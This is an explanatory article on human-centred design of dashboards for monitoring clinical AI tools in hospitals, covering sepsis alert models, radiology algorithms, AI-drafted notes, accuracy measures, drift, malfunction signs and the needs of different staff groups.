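# Human-centred design of dashboards for monitoring AI safety in hospitals

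## AI monitoring in hospitals and the people involved

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate and draft notes. An AI monitoring dashboard shows how those tools are working, such as whether they still receive data and how often their outputs are right. Its users are hospital staff, most of whom have other work to do. Its design therefore draws on both the safety monitoring of medical products and the study of how people use computer systems.

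### Three kinds of clinical AI, and the path of one prediction

Image analysis tools detect or measure features in images such as chest scans and photographs of the retina. Risk prediction tools use data from the electronic patient record to score a patient's risk of something happening soon. A common target is sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Text generation tools use language models to draft visit notes, summaries and replies to patients. In a national survey reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review), 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

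The three kinds of tool differ in when anyone can check the output. A radiologist can look at the scan the tool analysed, and a doctor can compare a draft note with what the patient said. A nurse who receives a risk score can't check it this way because the predicted event hasn't happened yet, and it may never happen if the team treats the patient in time.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how risk scores from COMPOSER, a sepsis model in two emergency departments at UC San Diego, are produced and added to patients' records. When a patient arrives, the hospital's systems send an admission message to a cloud platform, which keeps a list of current patients. Once an hour, the platform extracts each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications, and passes them to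 the model. The model estimates the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, or returns the label "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from its training cases. The platform then writes the score and the main reasons for it into the patient's record.

If the score is above a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens that patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she does not suspect infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately. If she chooses to notify the doctor, she can send the message from inside the alert. The doctor then decides whether to give antibiotics. The hospital chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart.

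Over five months the model produced about 235 alerts a month, and nurses responded to more than half of them by saying they would notify the doctor. In-hospital deaths among sepsis patients were 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% projected statistically from earlier months. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study was a before-and-after comparison with no simultaneous control group and found a significant fall at only one of the two hospitals.

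Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, or about one every eighteen days. If the hourly extraction failed and the alerts stopped, a nurse could work for two weeks without seeing anything unusual, so someone else has to monitor the tool.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Whoever watches needs a way of counting right and wrong alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. The researchers studied four US health systems and set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Scaled to 1,000 hospital visits, the results at the University of Michigan come to roughly these counts:

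| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 25 of 188, or 13%.

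Bedside staff mostly experience the last of these. They receive the 163 false alerts one at a time, while nobody gets a message about the 16 missed cases.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, it would drop to about 6% if sepsis occurred in 1.8% of visits, the rate at MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth's actual figure was 20%, because the model's specificity there was 96%. So a falling positive predictive value on a dashboard may mean that fewer patients have the condition, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

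A model's positive predictive value also depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the same Epic model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% across hospital stays and about 4% across individual predictions. Both figures are correct, but a dashboard that shows either one without naming the unit will mislead some users.

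### Why testing before launch is not enough

A vendor, the company that makes or sells a tool, usually tests it on data from hospitals other than the one that buys it. Wong and colleagues found that a sepsis model's performance varied across four health systems, even though each had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it ranged from 82% at Michigan to 92% at MetroHealth. The threshold that caught 60% of cases, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would have missed more cases, with no obvious sign that it was missing them.

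Some of the variation came from outside the model. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until the laboratory returns a blood count, so the laboratory's speed affects how many patients the tool can cover. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, dropped out of the analysis because they had no reliable score.

Image analysis also depends on its surroundings. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that screened for diabetic eye disease with an AI tool. According to an account of the fieldwork in NZ Optics, poor lighting produced photographs that the tool could not grade, and slow networks delayed screening or forced patients to rebook. A later Thai study, summarised in Retinal Physician, found that such a system could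 match retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. An accuracy figure based only on gradable images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected.

AI tools can also drift after launch, which means that their inputs, their outputs, or how their outputs relate to the truth can change over time. Dr Parikh, who studied drift in a national risk algorithm for US veterans, told HMP Global Learning Network that the largest shifts were in patients' use of health care. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) adds software updates, new scanners and altered workflows to the possible causes.

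Hospitals can narrow the gap with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patients while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat them. In San Diego, a team of physicians reviewed COMPOSER's output during a silent trial and adjusted the algorithm before launch. A silent trial can reveal that a tool is poorly suited to the hospital. It provides little evidence of how nurses will respond to alerts, since they receive none during the trial, and no evidence of how the tool will perform on next year's patients.

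### Algorithmovigilance and the comparison with drugs

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined the word algorithmovigilance by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harm once they are in general use. *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), from the Regenstrief Institute, which Embí then led, defines it as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Healthcare Innovation reported that Embí argued on a conference panel that even a late-stage drug trial with thousands of participants is small compared with the population that will take the drug, so some harms appear only after the trial.

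Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that drug studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants. In a study of 3,000 people, there is about a three in four chance that a harm affecting one patient in 10,000 would not occur at all.

Balendran and colleagues examine what AI monitoring could adopt from drug safety. Regulators require periodic safety reports on a drug after approval, and hospitals could likewise retest an AI tool on later patients and in other settings. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers can report a suspected drug reaction. An equivalent report for AI would record the software version, the equipment, the sequence of events and the working conditions, because AI tools' current automatic logs often lack that context.

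Drug safety also has methods for deciding whether a drug caused a reaction. Doctors may stop the drug to see whether the reaction fades, and sometimes give it again to see whether the reaction returns. For software, the paper proposes rerunning the case to reproduce the error, then testing how each component contributed to it. AI has an advantage over drugs here because a patient never returns to exactly the same state, while a hospital can rerun a model on exactly the same inputs, provided that it kept the inputs and the old version.

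The comparison with drugs is weaker when the product varies. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital and over time, so a regulator can pool thousands of scattered reports and find a pattern. A vendor can update software far more easily than a manufacturer can change a drug, and a hospital can tune the software or change its threshold. The four health systems in the Epic study were, in effect, running four variants under one name. A report that "the sepsis model" missed a case is of little use unless it gives the version, threshold and site.

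Monitoring AI also differs from monitoring drugs because AI depends more on local conditions. Balendran and colleagues argue that differences between patients are the main limit on generalisation for drugs, while AI is also limited by the clinical workflow and connections to other computer systems. A national database would struggle to detect a fault in one hospital's laboratory feed. Each hospital therefore has to do much of the work for AI that regulators do centrally for drugs, which is the main reason to give hospitals their own dashboards.

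El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring AI after launch, but that there was little evidence from mature systems in routine care and no settled standards for when to act. Working attempts include the Vanderbilt system that Embí outlined in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (2024). The term "algorithmovigilance" has also widened, and in *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) it covers complaints and user behaviour as well as drift.

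### Two displays and five groups of users

An AI monitoring dashboard is easily confused with a clinical dashboard that shows AI predictions, since both may carry the name of the same tool. A hospital in San Diego has both kinds of display. Its COMPOSER alert is a patient alert, which concerns one patient and prompts a nurse to act immediately. A message about the tool itself is a monitoring warning. The hospital's data quality dashboard tracks the median value of every input to the model and compares it with limits from the training data. The team also checks sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly, and has a plan to retrain the model if they fall below preset levels.

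The "indeterminate" label can be used on both the clinical display and the monitoring dashboard, but for different readers and at different levels of aggregation. For one patient, it means that clinicians must judge without the model's help, so it belongs on the clinical display. If the share of indeterminate results doubled in a week, that change would belong on the monitoring dashboard because it would be evidence about the tool or its data.

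Those readers include the people who operate a hospital's AI tools, use their output or maintain them. ISO's international standard on human-centred design, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), counts all of these people as users. In a hospital, they fall into five groups.

The bedside clinician, a nurse or doctor, receives the AI tool's output and is often the first to see an odd result, but sees it in only one patient at a time. The clinical lead for a tool is a senior clinician who is responsible for its use in a department and can judge whether an odd result matters medically. The informatics team installs, connects, maintains and checks clinical software, so it can see a broken data feed but usually does not see the patients affected.

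The governance committee decides which tools the hospital adopts, restricts or withdraws. Accreditation is making this work more important. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 that covers governance as one of its five areas. The vendor knows the model's design and training data but often sees the least of what happens on any one ward. Each group's legal duties are separate from what it can see.

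These roles can overlap. In a small hospital, one doctor may be clinical lead, committee member and bedside user. A hospital that builds its own tool also takes on the vendor's role. The radiology group in *State of the AI* (2026) writes its own algorithms and a monitoring plan for each. Either that group or another team monitors every step in an image's path from scanner to viewer.

### Human-centred design and its methods

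Human-centred design means basing a tool on the study of its users and their work, and testing it repeatedly with those users. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Usability therefore depends on who is using a display, for what and where. A dashboard that suits an analyst at a desk may be useless to a charge nurse with two minutes between patients. The standard, which ISO confirmed as current in 2025, also explains that designers must go through more than one round of design because people can express their needs better when they have a possible solution in front of them.

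Five methods do most of the work.

- Observation, in which researchers watch people at their jobs, can reveal conditions that nobody thinks to mention, such as the lighting in the Thai clinics, but it cannot reveal people's reasons, and AI failures may be too rare to happen while anyone is watching.
- A formative interview, held before the design is settled, can reveal those reasons and past incidents, but it cannot reveal what people would actually do, only what they remember or expect.
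- Participatory design, in which users work out the design together with the designers, can reveal what each group wants and where those wishes conflict, but it cannot reveal whether the resulting display works under pressure.
- Heuristic evaluation, in which experts compare a screen with a list of general design principles, can quickly reveal unclear labels and missing error messages, but it cannot reveal whether the screen helps anyone do the job.
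- A usability test, in which typical users attempt set tasks, often while thinking aloud, can reveal where they get stuck, but it cannot reveal whether they would open the dashboard at all on a busy day.

Expert inspection and user testing can find different problems, although they are often treated as substitutes because experts are easier to arrange than nurses. *A combination of two methods for evaluating the usability* (Khajouei and Farahani, 2020) compared them on an Iranian hospital information system. Eight specialists inspected the screens, and 35 students worked through realistic tasks while thinking aloud. The two methods found 423 problems in total. Expert inspection alone found 39% of them, user testing alone found 36%, and both methods found the remaining 25%.

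The inspection found about 41% of the problems that the user tests found, close to the bottom of the 40 to 60% range that *Usability of a Patient Education and Motivation Tool Using Heuristic Evaluation* (2009) gives from earlier work. User tests were much better at exposing wasted effort, such as extra steps and needless scrolling, while inspection found more faults that make a system hard to learn or make errors more likely.

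The students were using the system for the first time, in a laboratory, so the study provides more evidence about newcomers' difficulties than about experienced staff on a ward. This limit matters more for a monitoring dashboard than for most software, because on most days the dashboard has no problems to show. A test session of 35 to 45 minutes, as in this study, cannot establish whether anyone will still be looking at it six months later. ISO includes long-term monitoring among its evaluation methods, and it is hard to see what could replace it for these displays.

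## What counts as a malfunction and how it shows

An AI tool malfunctions when it no longer does, in practice, what its users rely on it to do. This includes a server crash, but also a model that runs without error on the wrong laboratory data. Regulators usually start from what the maker intended, which leaves out several problems hospital staff need to know about.

### Intended performance and actual reliance

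The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a report when a medical device fails to perform as intended in a way that could cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database. The reports listed 91% of the events as malfunctions, but some of these were users' mistakes, such as loading an expired cartridge of glucose test strips.

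A deeper difficulty is that each report concerns one event. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That doesn't show a malfunction, because the tool also gave a 20% chance of no disease. If the tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single case would prove it. Babic and colleagues conclude that many faults in AI devices appear only across a large group of patients, so a system of individual reports can't detect them.

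*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) defines an alert malfunction as an undesired output during a given clinical workflow. Including the workflow improves the definition, but it still misses alerts that never appear, because they have no output. Wright, Hickman and colleagues found this failure particularly hard to detect in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). They studied decision support software in general, where the causes included changed codes, software upgrades and people disabling rules by accident. AI tools that take their data from the same hospital systems can have the same faults.

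### Seven kinds of malfunction and their earliest signs

Staff rarely know the cause of a fault when they first meet it, so it helps to sort malfunctions by what they would see.

| What happens | Earliest available sign | Who is placed to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expected result is missing | An error in the system log, or a gap where the result should be | Informatics team, or the clinician waiting for the result |
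| The tool silently never ran | A run count at or near zero | Informatics team |
| The output is wrong | A sudden change in one input or in the spread of scores; a result that doesn't fit the patient | Informatics team; bedside clinician |
| Accuracy declines slowly | Predicted risks that move away from actual event rates | Informatics team, once outcomes arrive |
| Errors are concentrated in one patient group | A higher error or failure rate in that group | Informatics team and clinical lead together |
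| Text is fluent but false | A statement that nothing in the consultation supports | The clinician who was there |
| Staff use a sound tool wrongly | An unusual pattern of use | Clinical lead, informatics team |

A missing result is obvious only to someone who expects it. A radiologist waiting for a kidney measurement will notice if it doesn't appear, but a nurse who seldom gets a sepsis alert won't notice that the alerts have stopped.

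Wrong output can be just as hard to see at the bedside. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, a model that scores inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals on their likely need for palliative care. One of its 126 inputs was troponin, a blood test for heart damage. When the clinical practice adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the model's training data, the monitoring platform showed troponin tests gradually disappearing. A clinician would have seen only a score that looked like any other. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old input.

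A dashboard can miss a model's slow decline if it tracks the wrong measure of accuracy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models remained good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, worsened. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 patients given an 80% risk develop the injury. A graph of ranking performance alone would have stayed level while the percentages shown to clinicians became less accurate.

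Misuse is the most debatable kind of malfunction, since the software itself works correctly. In one case from the FDA's database, a patient received a negative result from a heart scan analysis and later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the first result was false, and the company traced the error to its analyst. This counts as a malfunction because the definition covers the tool as used, and the false result was as dangerous to the patient as one caused by a software fault. The definition does not address whether the analyst or the company was to blame.

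### Mayo Clinic's radiology algorithms

*State of the AI*, from the radiology department at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, gives an unusually detailed account of such signs in practice. It covers 17 algorithms that the department built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or process images. Monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, the developers often learned about a missing result from a radiologist who could not finish a report without it.

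Weekly run counts fell to zero for two algorithms. The first maps nerve fibre tracts on magnetic resonance scans. Its routing rules select scans by their text description, and somebody had changed that description, so the rules no longer matched any scans. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team corrected the rules. The second algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Its scans still had the expected description, but changes to the technical architecture stopped them from reaching the algorithm. Its original clinical sponsor pointed out that another model was available and already in use elsewhere, so the team retired this one.

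The team noticed both zeros in a weekly email of run counts and on control charts, which plot each count against its usual range. The two algorithms averaged 29 and 32 runs a week, while the one for body composition averaged 8,158. A single total for the department would have fallen by less than 1% when both stopped, so each tool needs its own count. Even then, a zero is only weak evidence of a malfunction for the least-used tools. If scans arrive at random, a working algorithm that averages three runs a week will have no runs in about one week in twenty.

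Failures of a third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain, took longer to explain. When it produced an outline, imaging specialists corrected it, with a median turnaround of 19 minutes. When it failed, they drew the outline from scratch, and the median rose to 44 minutes. The specialists often filed tickets about the failures, but each case looked unique. The team saw the pattern only when it pooled the cases for its 2024 annual review. Many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, though not every scan from those machines failed. The cause was the large image dimensions and thin slices that the new scanners often produce.

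The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on the large images before it failed, so specialists could have done the work by hand in less time than they spent waiting. The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and developed a new model for the new scanners. The monthly failure rate had climbed through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have thought the algorithm was working properly.

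Mayo also tracks whether people use the results, but every available measure has a known error. Counts of algorithm runs overstate use because the rules send some scans to an algorithm whether or not anyone wants the result. Clicks to accept, rework or reject a result are probably the best measure, but radiologists can read a result without clicking. Order counts can overstate or understate use because the choice of scan protocol determines whether the algorithm runs. Counts of mentions in radiologists' reports miss tools that only sharpen or combine images.

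The team discovered a case of misuse through an unexpected jump in clicks. A new user who wanted kidney stone results had also been clicking on body composition results listed in the same viewer. Clicking can put information into the patient's record, so the team explained the error to the user and revised its training material.

The people who built the algorithms wrote this account, and they do not estimate how many faults the monitoring missed. The account is good evidence that simple counts can reveal broken routing, but weaker evidence that they can reveal wrong output, which the team still learns about mainly from staff tickets and the specialists' corrections.

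### Late and missing ground truth

To measure accuracy directly, a hospital needs ground truth, the best available record of the right answer. This often arrives late. For example, a hospital can't check a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also comparing the same predictions with survival at five days, as an early warning. This check is less useful for faults that mainly affect patients who die after day five.

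Sometimes ground truth is unavailable unless someone builds a way to collect it. Control Tower's developers planned to record which patients received palliative care, but this required a separate data pipeline. They had to leave the feature out when the model's clinical trial began recruiting before the platform was ready. Even that record would have shown only the care doctors arranged, which may differ from what patients needed.

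Hospitals can ask clinicians to rate each AI result, but few clinicians do so. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging system that invites ratings. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated 14.9% of the AI reports, and 78.1% of those ratings were positive. This doesn't mean the AI was 78% accurate, because clinicians chose which reports to rate and left most unrated.

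### When treatment makes a correct prediction look false

Ground truth can be misleading even when it is available on time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a ward patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The model gives one patient a high risk, doctors immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure remains stable. The model correctly predicted what would have happened without treatment, but the record shows an alert followed by no event, which looks like a false alarm.

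Some invented figures for 1,000 patients show how much this can distort a dashboard. The model and its 150 alerts are the same in both columns.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the predicted events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events among the 150 patients with an alert | 60 | 30 |
| Events among the 850 patients without an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
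| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

If the treatment worked every time, positive predictive value and sensitivity would both fall to zero, and a very useful model would appear to have failed. Negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who have no event, would stay the same because the alerts did not change those patients' care. But it is a poor substitute, because in this example a tool that never gave an alert would still score 90%.

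Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give a correction. Let CE be the change in the overall event rate that the tool causes. Then:

true positive predictive value = observed value − CE ÷ share of patients with an alert

In the example, events fall from 100 to 70 per 1,000, so CE is −0.03. The correction gives 0.20 + 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.40, the original 40%. CE is hard to find because nobody can count events that didn't happen. The method estimates it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients have received it since launch. Here, 150 extra treatments per 1,000 patients, lowering the risk by an average of 20 percentage points each, again give −0.03.

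When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points in the researchers' simulations, observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% of its true value, and sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. On real wards, the method requires the untestable assumption that no unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients affects the result. It also allows for only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis model that scores every patient hourly.

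A hospital could instead withhold the tool's output from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group. This keeps staff responses to the output from affecting the result, but it becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the tool. A more modest step is to show the positive predictive value alongside how often staff acted on the alerts. As Balcarcel and colleagues point out, apparently poor accuracy may indicate success when staff follow the recommendations closely.

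The opposite distortion is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. Doctors offer a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so they don't offer it to this patient. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimate for similar patients falls towards zero.

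### What proxy measures can and can't reveal

A proxy measure is something a hospital can measure immediately and use in place of accuracy, such as run counts, clicks, or comparisons of recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones. The Control Tower team did not have the outcomes, so its platform plotted two weeks of daily risk scores and compared them with the scores on the training data.

No design can make comparisons of this kind detect a change in the right answers when the inputs keep the same pattern. A model's output depends only on its inputs, so the outputs keep the same pattern too, and every graph stays flat. Guan and colleagues call this concept shift and give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the diagnosis for patients with the same features. Detecting it requires ground truth. The comparisons can also produce false signals, because an input that the model gives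 little weight can change a great deal without affecting accuracy. Control Tower's platform therefore ranks inputs by their importance to the model.

Another proxy is agreement between models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a group of other models alongside a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull, and used their agreement to judge how far to trust each result. They tested this on 2,919 scans. The method doesn't need access to the inner workings of a commercial product, which helps hospitals, but models that share a weakness can agree on the same wrong answer.

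### Using radiology reports as approximate ground truth

Imaging tools have a closer substitute for ground truth, because a radiologist writes a report on every scan. A language model can read the reports and record whether each one describes the finding. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, with 29,766 head scans from fourteen hospitals that used a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull. Once a day, a program collected each report's conclusion, passed it to eight language models and combined their votes. The researchers ran a ninth model, GPT-4o, separately.

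Both the reports and the language models are sources of error. Radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to classify, for instance because they contained only a note that nothing had changed. The language models made mistakes such as counting scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull. The best model classified 79% of the clear reports correctly. This figure understates its accuracy, because the sample consisted mainly of cases where the detector and the language models disagreed.

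The same detector's apparent sensitivity on the same scans ranged from 46% to 53%, and its apparent positive predictive value from 59% to 74%, depending on which models read the reports. A hospital that changed its report-reading model could easily mistake the resulting shift on its dashboard for a change in the detector. Overall accuracy stayed close to 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about the same, because only about 5% of the scans showed bleeding.

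The comparison also has a bias that no language model can remove, because the radiologists could see the detector's result before they wrote their reports. If the detector missed a bleed and the radiologist then missed it too, the comparison would count the miss as a correct negative.

Even so, the method produces more labels than any hospital could afford to pay doctors to write, which makes it possible to look for errors in particular patient groups. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) used GPT-4o in a study of 52,719 head scan reports, with 36 labels for the type, location, age and size of any bleeding. Doctors labelled only 500 of the reports by hand.

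### Checking text that AI has written

A draft note can be checked from the start against the conversation it is meant to record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial note-writing tools. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that still counted as an error after strict checking by other AI models. Two of the tools described physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. The tools had no access to patient records, and the rate fell to 24.8% after excluding the invented identities and dates that access would have prevented.

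The result depended heavily on the instructions given to the checking models. On a sample of the same suspected errors, the models confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An error rate for AI text therefore means little on a dashboard unless the checking standard is shown with it, and a change in that standard would look like a change in the tool.

Language models are fairly good at checking what a text contains. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares generated clinical text with the patient's record, and Fox and colleagues report that the best version of such a checker from Chung's group agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. *Artificial Authority* (2026) describes a model that graded summaries of patient records much as clinicians did, in 22 seconds instead of about ten minutes. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically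 relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for two models tested on radiology reports without worked examples. Both models were well behind the best available by then, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

Omissions are much harder to catch, and in three published audits by human reviewers they made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how well AI checkers could tell the flawed note from the clean one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers attribute this gap to omissions leaving no words for the model to examine.

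Rewording the question or taking votes did not solve the problem. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If 15% of a clinic's notes had an omission, the checker would correctly flag about 55 of every 1,000 notes, wrongly flag about 53, and miss about 95 with omissions. Real performance may differ, since the benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial tools.

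This may also explain the strong result in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026), where several language models voted on whether summaries contained certain key facts. Their votes agreed with a panel of seven doctors more closely than a single expert did (81% against 67%, corrected for chance agreement). Clinicians had written the list of key facts, so the models did not have to work out for themselves what was missing. A hospital could monitor a small sample of notes in the same way and use the checks for false statements, which take less work, on the rest.

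### Three hard cases

A vendor's deliberate update counts as a malfunction only if staff lose something they relied on, even if it changes many outputs. Suppose a hospital has set its alert threshold for one version of a sepsis model, and the next version generally gives lower scores. Nurses will stop getting some of the alerts they used to get, although the new version works as the vendor intended and may rank patients better. Language models can change in less obvious ways. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions some months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The earliest sign of such a change is a new version number, if the vendor discloses it, so every graph of the tool's performance should show the date of each update.

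A rise in disease prevalence can make a model malfunction for some users but not for others. At Michigan, the second version of Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of 83%, and 4.1% of visits involved sepsis. If that share doubled to 8.2%, the positive predictive value would rise from 13% to about 24%, so nurses who rely on the alerts would find them right more often and see no malfunction. But a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk where 20% do, which matters to a doctor who relies on the percentage it gives. For that doctor the tool has malfunctioned, even though its software and sensitivity are unchanged.

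An accurate tool that nobody uses is harder to classify. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who ignore an unhelpful triage tool and never report it, because poor usability doesn't normally count as a reportable problem. If nobody relies on the tool, it can't fail them, so by the definition it has not malfunctioned. But the governance committee may still be relying on it, unaware that the wards have stopped. If the committee counts the tool among the hospital's protections against missed sepsis, it overestimates how safe patients are, and a graph of the model's accuracy would reinforce that mistake. The dashboard needs to show use alongside accuracy, even though the measure of use will be imperfect, as at Mayo.

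## What each user needs to see

An AI monitoring dashboard has to serve five groups of users from the same data, and they need to see different things. For example, a graph showing that nobody uses an accurate tool would be valuable to a governance committee but useless to a nurse with a few seconds to decide whether to act on an alert from that tool.

### The questions users bring

The bedside clinician wants to know whether she can rely on this score now. It is usually best to show her nothing about the tool's status, because a green tick beside every score would be one more thing to read and staff would soon stop noticing it. She does need a short message if the score is out of date, if the tool lacked an important input, or if the patient is outside the group the tool suits.

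In *Beyond Deployment*, from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), Susannah Rose, who leads AI governance work at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gives a hypothetical case of a model being used for a patient it isn't meant for. The model predicts kidney function in very sick intensive care patients, but its results also appear in other patients' records. A doctor sees a reassuring figure for an outpatient and delays treatment. No graph of the model's accuracy would reveal this problem, since the model may work well in intensive care. Labelling the score with the patients it applies to would help, but hiding it for everyone else would be better.

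An imaging tool can show a warning beside a single doubtful result. Fang and colleagues tested a group of checking models on head scans, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes using these models to signal low confidence while the radiologist is still looking at the scan. The informatics team can use the same measurement as a weekly figure, the share of scans on which the models disagree.

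That team usually opens the dashboard to find out what broke. The team needs a separate graph for each input and each step in the data's path, with software updates and laboratory changes marked on the same time axis. At Mayo, the graph of a single input, troponin, revealed the new laboratory code.

A clinical lead needs to see a tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that prove correct, to decide whether it is still right often enough to deserve her department's attention. A general measure of accuracy may not be enough to judge this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a readmission model that ranked patients from low to high risk reasonably well but was wrong most of the time when it flagged someone as high-risk. An analyst who looked at the ranking measure could fairly say this model was working well, even if a team got ten alerts a week and only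 one or two of those patients came back to hospital.

| User | Question | View | Level of detail | Refresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedside clinician | May I rely on this now? | A short message beside the result, only when there is a problem | One patient, one tool | With each result |
| Informatics team | What broke, and when? | Inputs, run counts, errors and version dates | Every step in one tool's data path | Minutes to hours |
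| Clinical lead | Is it still right often enough for our patients? | Accuracy by patient group, use by staff, a list of missed cases | One tool, down to single cases | Monthly, and after any warning |
| Governance committee | Which tools need review? | One row per tool, with the reason for concern and a named owner | The whole hospital | Before each meeting, with urgent changes at once |
| Vendor | Is the fault in our product? | A report with version, threshold, settings and example cases | One version at one site | When the hospital finds a fault |

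The right refresh rate depends on how fast the data can change and how fast the reader can act. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, produces scores every hour. If it were checked only once a day, nurses could go without alerts for most of a day before anyone noticed.

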